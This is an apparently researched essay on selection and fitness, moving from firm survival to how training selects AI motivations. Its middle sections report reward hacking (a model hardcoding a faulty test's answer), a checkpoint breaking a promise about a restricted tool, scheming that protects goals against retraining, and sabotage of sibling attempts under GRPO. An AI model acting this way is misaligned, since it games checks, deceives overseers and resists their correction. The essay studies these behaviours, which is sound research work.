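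If new firms keep arriving and some of them can last forever, the lasting firms accumulate while the profit maximizers keep dying. The share of firms that are profit maximizers therefore falls towards zero, but this can take a very long time. In the example above, a profit maximizer lasts about 120 years on average, so if 100 start every year, their number levels off at about 12,000. If only one new firm a year lasts forever, the lasting firms will take 12,000 years to match that number.

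Real firms can also raise more money after a run of losses. Dutta and Radner reply that if each rescue costs more than the last, the owner will eventually give up. Takeovers are a harder problem for the cautious firm, because its cash makes it worth buying. They accept that this threat may limit how much cash a firm can hold. Their preliminary work on firms that compete for customers gave a weaker result, in which profit maximizers were neither sure to survive nor to fail.

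The result is bad for the firm but not necessarily for its owners, who have received their dividends and can use them to start another firm. How their wealth then compares with other investors' depends partly on how accurate their beliefs are. Blume and Easley report their 2006 finding that when equally patient investors can trade on every possible event, only those with the most accurate beliefs keep any wealth in the long run. When some of these trades are impossible, optimists can bid up an asset's price until a well-informed investor rationally chooses to spend more now and save less, so that over time the optimists get the wealth.

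These results are about models, and the long lives of some profitable firms would not be enough to show what real markets select. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. In each of them, the winner of the first toss has stayed ahead for a decade by luck alone, so we cannot judge a century-old firm's decisions without knowing how many similar firms started.

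### One firm's four choices

Suppose the company with 20 bakeries has the earnings and the $8.4 million of cash from the table above, plus another $1 million to spend this year. It could pay the $1 million to its owners, open two more bakeries, cut its prices for a year or add to its reserves.

The best sites are taken, so the new bakeries would add only $40,000 a year to average earnings. At 5 per cent interest, those extra earnings are worth $800,000, before allowing for extra risk. The price cut would raise the company's share of local sales from 20 to 25 per cent, but the new customers would leave when prices went back up. Whatever the company does this year, it will pay a fixed dividend of $500,000 a year from then on.

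| Choice | Paid to owners now | Bakeries | Share of sales this year | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a dividend | $1 million | 20 | 20% | 88% |
| Open branches | 0 | 22 | 22% | 85% |
| Cut prices | 0 | 20 | 25% | 88% |
| Build reserves | 0 | 20 | 20% | 90% |

An owner who wants the most valuable dividends should take the money, since $1 million now is worth more than the new bakeries. A manager who wants more copies of the shops should open branches, but this lowers the company's chance of survival, because all the bakeries have good and bad years together and a larger chain loses more in a bad one. A manager who wants the largest market share should cut prices, as in the duopoly. One who wants the company to last should build reserves.

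Which choice maximizes resources depends on whose resources count and how they are measured. If the manager values assets at what they would earn, $1 million in cash is better than two bakeries worth $800,000. If the manager counts ovens and shops, the bakeries are better. If the family's resources are what matter, a dividend reinvested elsewhere at 5 per cent grows faster than money put into bakeries that return 4 per cent.

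The objectives conflict less in more extreme circumstances. If the two bakeries added $150,000 a year, an owner who cared only about dividends would open them too. If the company had only $500,000 in cash, keeping the extra $1 million would raise the expected value of a profit-maximizing owner's dividends by about $5 million. Dutta and Radner find that when cash is nearly gone, such an owner runs the firm as though survival were the only goal.

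## What fitness could mean for a trained AI model

An AI model that set out to maximize its own fitness would have nobody to tell it what to maximize. Several kinds of selection would act on it at once, and a behaviour that succeeds under one can fail under another. Training changes the model's weights, developers choose which version to release, users choose which model to use, and the text that one instance writes can influence other instances.

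### Training, release, adoption and copying

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a coding model has to write a function, and one of the ten tests is wrong, so a correct function passes only nine. If the model adds a line that returns the wrong answer that the faulty test expects whenever that test runs, it passes all ten, and training makes this trick more common.

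Developers also run tests that aren't used in training, and use the results to decide what to release. If they discover the trick, they may retrain the model or release a different version. This favours models that do what developers want, or at least seem to. Users don't see either set of tests. They compare prices and finished programs, and a model that attracts more users will run as more instances even if a rival passes more tests.

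Text can spread without any change to the weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen, 2025) describes a store of memories that every instance of a model can read and add to. An instance might leave a note there about the faulty test. If instances that read the note tend to write similar ones, such notes will become common whether or not they help with later tasks.

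### From an action to influence

Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, follows the success of something smaller than a whole model. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI that affects what it does, such as a cleaning robot's tendency to grab rubbish when it sees some. The pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the AI's behaviour. As an illustration, Mallen suggests removing the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change:

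influence in a situation = KL(AI without the pattern ‖ AI with it)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if removing the pattern doesn't change the probabilities. Selection favours patterns that gain influence, so a pattern's fitness is how much its own actions cause it to have influence later, while the AI is doing useful work in deployment.

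Mallen's main example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model that judges the answers. The causal chain is

action → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run consequences

Reward leads to influence because the training algorithm strengthens the patterns that produced high-reward actions. To predict whether training will favour a pattern, we work out which actions it leads to, how much reward those actions receive, and how much influence the pattern gains as a result.

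In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result. Mallen uses the word only to predict behaviour and does not assume that anything inside the AI resembles a desire. Some motivations gain influence only if the AI pursues them in a particular way. An AI that wanted a high reward figure in the log files could pass more tests, which would raise both the logged figure and the reward used in training. If it edited the logs instead, training would not reinforce the edit.

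Three families of motivation can produce the behaviour that training favours most:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that comes after it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run might seek influence because it could then make more paperclips.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing the judge, that together earn the maximum reward.

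A kludge is an adaptation executor, because it gets selected without aiming at selection. A schemer aims at selection, but only as a means to some other goal. The closest match to an explicit fitness maximizer is a fitness-seeker that wants the influence itself, because one that wants reward is still pursuing a proxy.

An AI that wanted only what its developers intended would do slightly worse than any of these whenever the reward was flawed. With the faulty test, it would write the correct function and pass nine of the ten tests.

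Mallen's main argument against kludges resembles Hanson's argument that explicit goals do better in varied environments. An AI facing a new kind of task may have no suitable habit but still know which actions would earn reward. Training then strengthens whatever general motivation led it to take those actions. But if developers use only a few reward functions, one narrow motivation for each could be enough.

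Reward alone doesn't determine which of several equally rewarded motivations a model learns, so Mallen looks at other influences. A single goal that applies everywhere may take up less of the network than many separate habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming, so there are many more possible schemers. A reader objected that such counting proves nothing unless we know which goals neural networks tend to learn. Habits are quicker to compute than plans. A schemer's reasons for seeking reward may also fade if training never gives it an occasion to do anything else, which would turn it into a reward-seeker.

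Training also falls well short of finding the behaviour that earns the most reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying tricks that would have raised their reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text. Mallen therefore treats fitness as one factor in predicting an AI's motivations, and does not expect training to always produce the fittest one.

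### Return, reward and deployment

In January 2026, Mallen divided fitness-seekers further in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, according to which link of the chain they want and over what period.

A return-on-the-action seeker wants the reward that follows its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens an action taken at time t in proportion to its return,

G_t = r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

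where r_t is the reward at time t and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker pursues reward for the whole episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. An episode can be shorter or longer than a conversation. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for reviewing its work, the review is a separate episode. If several conversations contribute to one result and share its reward, they form a single episode.

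A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the AI that does the work after training, whether or not this brings it reward.

Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode. Every action then has the same return, so the first two goals lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour if training credits different steps with different scores. Suppose a model writes a plan and then a program. Both steps get credit for the test results, but only the planning step gets credit for how closely the program follows the plan. Departing from the plan would raise the test score by one point and lower the plan-following score by three. An AI that wanted the highest total would keep to the plan, but an AI that wanted the highest return on its current action would abandon the plan at the programming step to gain the extra point.

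An AI could also want reward beyond its current episode, for every instance that runs on the same weights. Much of the text that models learn from treats an AI as one individual with one name, which may encourage this broader goal. Training can work against it when episodes affect one another. If two instances write parts of the same program and each earns reward for its own part, an instance that spends time helping the other will earn less, and training will weaken its tendency to help. If episodes are isolated, nothing in training works against the broader goal. An AI may need to change little to move from one goal to the other, because they differ only in whose reward counts.

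"Influence in deployment" is as imprecise as "more descendants". One AI might be satisfied with reviewing code alongside other models, while another might want to do all the most important work. The first cares only whether it has some influence, which is like counting a lineage as fit if it persists, while the second cares how much influence it has. Influence can also be measured over different periods. Mallen expects influence-seekers to care about the period over which selection acts on them, such as the next update or the coming deployment, and regards concern with influence decades from now as more typical of a schemer.

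### When high reward rules out deployment

AIs with these goals should act the same way as long as high reward leads to deployment. To tell them apart, developers can run what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The model knows that if it accepts, the developers will try to remove the tendency before deploying the model. Suppose it would earn 100 points by accepting and 10 by refusing. An AI that wants reward on the episode should accept, because nothing after the episode matters to it, while an AI that wants influence in deployment should refuse.

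Refusing does not prove that an AI wants influence for its own sake, because a schemer would also refuse, as would an AI that simply wanted to do what its developers intended. To distinguish an AI that wants influence for its own sake from a schemer that wants paperclips, the developers could promise that if the AI agreed to retire, they would build a factory that made more paperclips than the AI could by staying in use.

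| What the AI wants | 100 points for doing harm, then no deployment | A paperclip factory, then no deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the current action | Accepts | Indifferent |
| Reward on the episode | Accepts | Indifferent |
| Influence in deployment | Refuses | Refuses |
| Paperclips in the long run | Refuses | Accepts |
| What its developers intend | Refuses | Does what they prefer |

The table assumes that the AI has only one goal, understands its situation and believes the offers. Mallen expects real AIs to have mixed motivations.

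In the honest test, training and release also select for opposite behavior, since training would reinforce the AI that accepted and the developers would reject it. If developers keep removing models that visibly want reward, the remaining models may do what the developers intend, or they may want influence or be schemers. Mallen considers this a likely path to misaligned AIs that are hard to remove. This bears on Hanson's prediction because an AI facing several kinds of selection may do better by aiming at selection itself than at success in any one of them.

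### Capped updates and competing attempts

Training can favour something other than the highest expected return. Many training methods limit how much one update can change the model. Mallen gives a typical cap of about 20 per cent on the change in an action's probability. Once an action's return is high enough to reach the cap, a higher return does not increase the action's influence.

Suppose each point of return raises an action's probability by 2 per cent of its current value, up to the cap of 20 per cent. A safe action returns 8 points. A risky one has a 20 per cent chance of returning 50 points and otherwise returns nothing.

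| Action | Expected return | Expected rise without a cap | Expected rise with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8 | 16% | 16% |
| Risky | 10 | 20% | 4% |

An AI that maximized expected return would take the risk, while one that maximized its expected influence would choose the safe option. If the cap also applies to decreases, the second AI should gamble when it faces losses. A certain loss of 8 points would lower the action's probability by 16 per cent, but a 20 per cent chance of losing 50 points would lower it by only 4 per cent on average.

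A cap might produce an AI that thinks about its influence, but Mallen finds it just as plausible that the AI would still care about return, with each additional point mattering less than the last. Its goal would then be to maximize the expected value of u(return), where u is a function that levels off. Such an AI would be cautious about return in the way Okasha's animal is cautious about food.

Some training methods reward relative success. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the scores. In the usual version, the strength of the update for each attempt depends on

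(score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

If four attempts all score 6, none has an advantage over the others. Suppose one attempt lowers the other three scores to 5. The average falls to 5.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so that attempt now has an advantage of 1.73, although its own score has not changed. Legitimately raising its own score to 7 would have given it the same advantage. So would lowering the others to zero, because the formula divides by the standard deviation.

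An AI that wanted only a high score for its own attempt would have no reason to do this. Mallen suggests that such training could favour an AI that wants a higher score than its siblings, if attempts can affect one another, but doesn't report a case of it. All four attempts use the same weights, so an AI that counted copies of its weights would not gain either. The pattern that caused the sabotage gains at the expense of other patterns in the same model. If every attempt sabotaged the others equally, they would all score less and none would have an advantage, as happened when both firms in the duopoly tried to get ahead.

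### Whether these goals would survive reflection

An AI that left training as a fitness-seeker might not remain one. Mallen expects that its values could shift as it thinks about them during deployment, and that instances could pass the changes to one another through shared memories or further training.

One reason is that a goal limited to the present gives an AI little incentive to preserve it. An AI that wants reward on this episode does not care what it will want in the next one. If it also cares slightly about the distant future, it has a reason to influence what later instances want. Over many rounds of reflection, the weaker long-term goal could displace the stronger short-term one. Mallen is not sure of this, because changes to an AI's motivations also have immediate effects, and short-term goals may give it reasons to resist those changes.

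Success could have a similar effect on an influence-seeker. Once its developers have deployed it and it has little more influence to gain in the near term, any small concern it has with longer-term influence will weigh more heavily in its decisions.

Mallen's other reason is that "reward", "return" and "influence" apply poorly to situations far from training. Reward has a clear meaning while a grader is scoring the AI's work, but it is much less clear what an AI that wanted reward would do if it controlled the grader or had to decide what to do with the stars. An AI that wanted only to be selected would have a similar problem once nobody could replace it, because all its options would be equally good by that standard.

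This weakens Hanson's case for an explicit goal in new environments, because the goal has to be defined there. "More descendants" is better than "reward" in this respect, since an agent that has decided what counts as a copy can count its copies without a grader.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, raised a broader objection in a comment on the behavioral selection model. Habryka found the model helpful but said it leaves out reflection, which Habryka expects to be among the main things that shape the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen's article partly anticipates this objection, saying that long chains of reasoning, building on one another as human culture does, could produce preferences that have little to do with what training selected. It also warns that the model may fail if many advanced AIs design their successors' motivations in detail.

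Selection could still limit which goals an AI adopts through reflection. If an AI reasons its way to a goal that makes it less useful, its developers may retrain it or use a different model. That limit lasts only as long as the developers can tell what has changed and can replace the AI.

### Measuring whether models follow the grader

An AI that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do its job properly will behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

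They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension. They took two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models responded, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

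gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs that used comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The researchers had to give the two parties opposing preferences because models otherwise act as if different authorities agree. In an early experiment, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, but its documents described only the preferences of another authority, a fictional European law that favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. To check the improved method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

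Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. The average gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So training had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

In another experiment, this one involving honesty, the model promised a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped their preferences.

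| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it much less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect, and the checkpoint then kept its promise nine times in ten. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they drew attention to promises.

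Højmark and colleagues also used the method to compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to exploit faulty tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

These experiments apply the kibbutz test of an explicit goal to beliefs about a grader. The late o3 checkpoint adjusted its behaviour to its beliefs about the grader, whereas a model with a fixed taste for comprehensions would have written them whatever the grader wanted. This is good evidence that the checkpoint pursued the grader's approval, at least on tasks like these, and in some transcripts it gave that approval as its reason. When a user asked for an odd number but a note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, it chose an even number to satisfy the grader.

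A model that pursues approval may fail to get it. OpenAI reports that a model can correctly recognize a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following them. Like Yudkowsky's ill-informed fitness maximizer, such a model has a clear goal but fails to achieve it.

The o3 results do not show which kind of fitness-seeker the model was, or whether it was one at all. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both AIs that value the grader's approval for its own sake and AIs that want it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. In these experiments, following the grader would serve a schemer just as well as it would serve an AI that wanted return, reward or influence. The model was never offered a high reward that it could earn only by doing something that would keep it from being deployed.

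*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) bears more directly on the link between reward and influence. Højmark and Newman were reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when they noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training. The tests mentioned neither training nor future models. The model sometimes reasoned, for example, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely. In other cases it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

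An AI could want reward without ever thinking about how training changes it. GLM-5.3 was reasoning about how training would change it, which an AI has to understand before it can deliberately control which of its tendencies survive. Højmark and Newman think this habit most likely grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during training. But in their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. It cared about the next update because of how it would affect those goals, so its reasoning had the structure of a schemer's, even though the goals appeared to be good.

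## Whether a deliberate maximizer can do without proxies

An AI that wants reward is pursuing a proxy, because reward usually leads to selection but does not always. An agent that wanted fitness itself might seem to need no proxies at all. But "proxy" can mean three different things:

- A drive is something the agent values for itself. People who like sugar go on liking it after they learn that it harms them.
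- An estimate is something the agent uses for planning and is ready to revise. A chess player who judges positions by counting pieces will still give up a queen to force checkmate.
- A working definition is a measure that the agent adopts because nobody has settled what the target is. An agent that cannot decide between growth and persistence might settle on the number of its copies in 100 years.

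A deliberate maximizer could do without drives if it knew enough, unless it wanted them for their effect on rivals. It would still need estimates, because it has to act before it can observe the results. It would also need a working definition of fitness, however much it knew about the world.

### Delay and computation

The effects of an action on fitness may take generations to appear. The anthropologist Donald Symons, and Tooby and Cosmides in 1992, argued that animals therefore cannot use fitness itself as a guide. An animal that wanted to choose the mate who would give it the most grandchildren would have to wait for the grandchildren, and by then it would be too late to choose. It also could not work out the results in advance, because the possibilities multiply too quickly. With ten options at every step, looking eight steps ahead means comparing 100 million plans, and each further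 step multiplies that number by ten, so a mind that worked ten times as fast could look only one step further ahead.

Even an animal that lived to see the results would learn little from them, because it has so few offspring. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the opposite odds. Suppose an animal tries each option once and then commits to whichever brought more offspring, choosing at random after a tie. It will commit to the worse option a third of the time, so it will average 1.56 offspring from then on. An animal born with a taste for A will average 1.67. At these rates, the type with the taste will double its numbers relative to the other in ten generations.

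An agent that can read other individuals' records needs the taste less. If it compared 25 cases of each option, it would choose wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time. But records help only with options that others have tried in similar surroundings, and nobody can yet check a forecast for the next 1,000 years against the results. Faster computers may also help less than expected, because rivals who have them can plan further ahead, which makes them harder to predict.

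These arguments show that a deliberate maximizer needs estimates, but not that it needs drives. Chess programs examine millions of positions a second and still have to estimate the value of the positions where their search stops. But a program that finds a forced checkmate will sacrifice any piece to reach it. An agent could likewise treat its surviving children, or its copies still in use after a year, as evidence about its distant descendants, and ignore that evidence when it stopped being reliable.

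### When a taste makes up for a mistaken belief

Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people want so many things besides descendants. In their model, an animal either eats some food or goes without, and then either survives to reproduce or does not. It survives with probability p if it eats and q if it goes without. The animal gets a signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. It values survival at 1 and may also get a pleasure worth y from eating, so it eats if

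y + (estimate of p) − (estimate of q) > 0

If the animal interprets its signals correctly, the best value of y is zero. Otherwise, selection favours a taste or distaste that corrects its mistakes when it is nearly undecided.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the animal believes a signal about it that is pure noise, also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so on average it overrates its chances without food. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best y is 1/3. Their figures imply the following chances of survival.

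| | Values only survival | Also enjoys eating (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the noise | 50% | 52.5% |
| Knows that q is 1/3 | 55.6% | 50% |

The taste helps an animal that believes the noise but harms one that knows the truth, because that animal now eats at every opportunity, however dangerous. An animal that knows the odds and wants only to survive does best. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude more generally that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better if it valued only descendants.

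Evolving better beliefs would be much harder than evolving a taste. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but an inborn understanding of vitamin A would require a vast number of changes to the brain. Animals also cannot learn everything they need in time, since a famine can come next year even after generations of plenty. And if an animal uses one rule to interpret many kinds of signal, a rule that works in one situation will mislead it in others.

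On this account, the strength of a desire depends on both how much the thing is worth and how badly the agent judges. People can choose not to blink, but only for a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because we rarely have reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea. They explain temptation similarly. A steak on the table is harder to refuse than one that requires a hunt, perhaps because our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt better than the risk of a famine.

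A deliberate maximizer could read about vitamin A and look up how often famines occur, so it would need fewer such tastes. Computing power alone would not be enough, because the animal in the example cannot tell from a single signal whether it is noise. The maximizer would also need a record of how its past judgements turned out. If the record showed that it too often went without food by mistake, it could add a correction in favour of eating. This correction would be an estimate of its own error rather than a drive, and the maximizer could remove it when its information improved.

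### Experiments with other rewards

Computer scientists have tested whether limited agents do better with a goal that differs from their designers' goal. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues measured the fitness of simulated agents by how much food they ate. They then searched for the reward that led the agents to eat the most, and the candidates included one that rewarded only eating.

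In one experiment, a bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the end of the corridor. It also plans using only its present position, so it ignores having just found a corridor empty. Singh and colleagues ran each version 200 times for 10,000 steps.

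| What the bird gets reward for | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it has not done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because it expected worms where it had found them before. The best reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, which made the bird search the corridors one after another.

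In the other experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards, and the best one favoured opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes, so they already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

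More capable agents can do without these extra rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. With a few steps of planning, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, it could find a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward did better than one given only for eating.

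Sorg and colleagues also tested the hidden-worm task with a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal. It ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, while the forgetful bird with the best reward ate about 75. When rewarded only for eating, the forgetful bird ate about one worm in 116,000 steps.

Planning eight steps ahead is enough in a grid of nine squares, but nobody knows how many steps would be enough in the real world. An agent that can plan a little way ahead, but not far enough, may therefore benefit from extra drives for a long time.

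The researchers chose each reward by counting the food it led to, so the experiments do not show that an agent can succeed when nobody is aiming at the target. A deliberate maximizer could choose its own rewards this way. A bird that knew its memory was poor could adopt the rule "go where you have not been lately" to get more worms, and drop the rule if its memory improved.

### Dropping a proxy when it fails

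In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson expects explicit goals to do better in varied environments. An agent with such a goal can drop a habit as soon as it learns the habit no longer helps, whereas selection might need many generations to weaken a taste.

This advantage is smaller if the drives are general enough to work in several environments. Sorg and colleagues placed a simulated bird in a world with a dark room, where it could not tell two positions apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, finding about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. Adding a penalty for going where its predictions had been wrong, and a small bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, raised this to about 90.

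The researchers then used the same reward in another world, where a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird found about 78 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as with the best reward for that world (81) and far more than with a reward only for eating (34).

General drives can fail too. To encourage exploration, programmers sometimes give an agent extra reward for seeing things it could not predict. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) discusses how such an agent, if it finds a television that changes channels at random, stays to watch because it can never predict the next picture. An ideal learner would explore only when it expected exploring to increase its total return, so it would ignore the television. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that an agent that wanted only to reproduce would not need a curiosity drive. If it knew that a certain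 kind of inquiry usually helped it reproduce, it would inquire for that reason.

Lidayan and colleagues also describe a kind of bonus that guides an agent without replacing its goal. The designer gives a score φ to each situation, which can include what the agent has learned so far. At every step the agent receives

γ × φ(new situation) − φ(old situation)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, an agent that goes to a better situation and back again gains nothing, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form never change which way of learning is best. To guarantee that the behaviour an agent finally settles on is also unaffected, they require that φ never falls and has an upper limit. The television then eventually stops paying more than anything else. Such a bonus works like an estimate, since it can speed up the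 search for good actions without becoming a goal of its own.

### What a wrong proxy costs

People often quote Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One reason is that the option with the highest score probably owes some of its score to error. Suppose that an option's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If an option scores 10 above average, we should expect its true value to be only 5 above average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general formula, which for errors that average zero is

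expected true value above average = score above average × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true value and E is the variance of the error. If E is three times V, an option that scores 10 above average should be only 2.5 above average in truth.

Errors of this kind are disappointing but harmless, because the highest-scoring option is still the best bet. But when the researchers trained AI models to score well with an imperfect grader, the true score sometimes fell as the measured one rose, so some other kind of error must have been present.

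Extreme errors may be more common than extreme true values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) suggests that whether further optimization helps or harms depends mainly on which of the two is more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, high scores can even indicate low true value. It adds that a system that changes its own surroundings might create such errors through feedback, as a recommendation algorithm does if it addicts its users.

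Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider scoring errors that depend on an option's true value. In their example, the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. With one choice of numbers, the average option has a true value of 1 and a score of 3. Among options that score above 20, the average true value is only about 0.0025, and among those above 40 it is about a quarter of that. Only about one option in 400 scores above 20, so an agent that compared five options would probably not see one. An agent that searched a million would almost certainly choose a nearly worthless one.

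Something similar could happen to a model that used its number of copies as a proxy for its long-term prospects. Most ordinary ways of getting more copies involve being useful to someone. But a thorough search might find a way to fill unused disks with billions of copies that nobody would ever run.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy does worse than one that knows nothing. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would do all it could to rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with catastrophic results. Making the proxy safe would take an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. But Marklund and colleagues also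 show that an agent with the right amount of ability can produce valuable results even with an imperfect proxy.

More computing power therefore makes drives less necessary but makes a slightly wrong drive more dangerous. The theorem concerns proxies that stay fixed while the agent learns about its environment. A maximizer that revises its estimates as it learns can avoid this problem, provided it knows what it is estimating.

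### When the target has no agreed definition

If an agent's working definition of fitness is the number of its copies in 100 years, better forecasts will help it estimate how many copies each plan would leave, but not decide whether copies are the right thing to count. An agent could know the exact odds for a fast-growing but risky lineage and for a safer one of constant size, and still have no reason to prefer either until it had decided whether to maximize expected numbers or the chance of persisting.

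Goodhart's law also applies differently here. If the agent decides that copies in 100 years are what it wants, its measure has no error, and billions of copies on unused disks count as a success. If it treats the count as a proxy for something it has not yet defined, the disks may seem like a mistake, but it needs another standard to explain why. Hanson's view that the whole package has to reproduce could supply one, since copies that nobody runs cannot help make more. The agent would then have replaced its working definition with Hanson's, which has its own gaps.

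An agent that could not choose between definitions of fitness might look for plans that do fairly well on all of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures of one goal could reduce the harm from Goodhart's law, because the errors would partly cancel. This would help if growth and persistence were two imperfect measures of the same thing. If they are different goals, the agent has to decide how much weight to give each, and the weights become part of its working definition.

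### Correction by bankruptcy and extinction

An agent's mistakes about fitness may also have consequences that it cannot ignore. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes firms and animals as having two levels of learning. A firm's managers rely on quick measures, such as the number of daily users, which may be misleading. Bankruptcy is a slow and crude outside check, but a firm that keeps losing money cannot avoid it by doing well on its own measures.

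A bankrupt firm learns very little from its failure, because it has only one outcome by which to judge a huge number of decisions. But if many firms act in different ways, good decisions will on average be more common among the firms that survive.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained agents at two levels to play a capture-the-flag video game. The goal was to win matches, but wins and losses came too rarely for agents to learn from them quickly, so each agent learned from internal rewards for events within the game. After each set of matches, the researchers replaced weaker agents in a population of 30 with copies of stronger ones, altering the copies' internal rewards along with other settings. If an agent's rewards led it to collect points while its team lost, other agents' rewards would eventually replace them.

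Tracing the consequences of each decision can take far fewer attempts than judging by final results, but it takes more computation. Gwern compares methods for teaching a computer to balance a pole. A method that builds a model of the pole and plans with it can succeed after as few as ten attempts, whereas standard methods may still struggle after 10,000. But the planning method needs so much computation that it cannot handle much harder problems.

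Correction from outside works well only if there are many agents, they differ, and successful ones can reproduce accurately. Firms differ and fail, but Gwern points out that they do not copy themselves well. A new division may lack whatever made its parent successful, and large differences in efficiency persist for years. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, are exact, so they share the same drives and working definition. If these are fatally wrong, all the copies may fail together, and only a rival can learn from the failure.

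Bankruptcy and extinction also depend on what agents do, whatever their reasons. In Alchian's example, travellers who happened to take the road with petrol stations did as well as they would have with a map. An agent with a lucky proxy can even do better than one that knows the target, because working out the best action takes time and effort.

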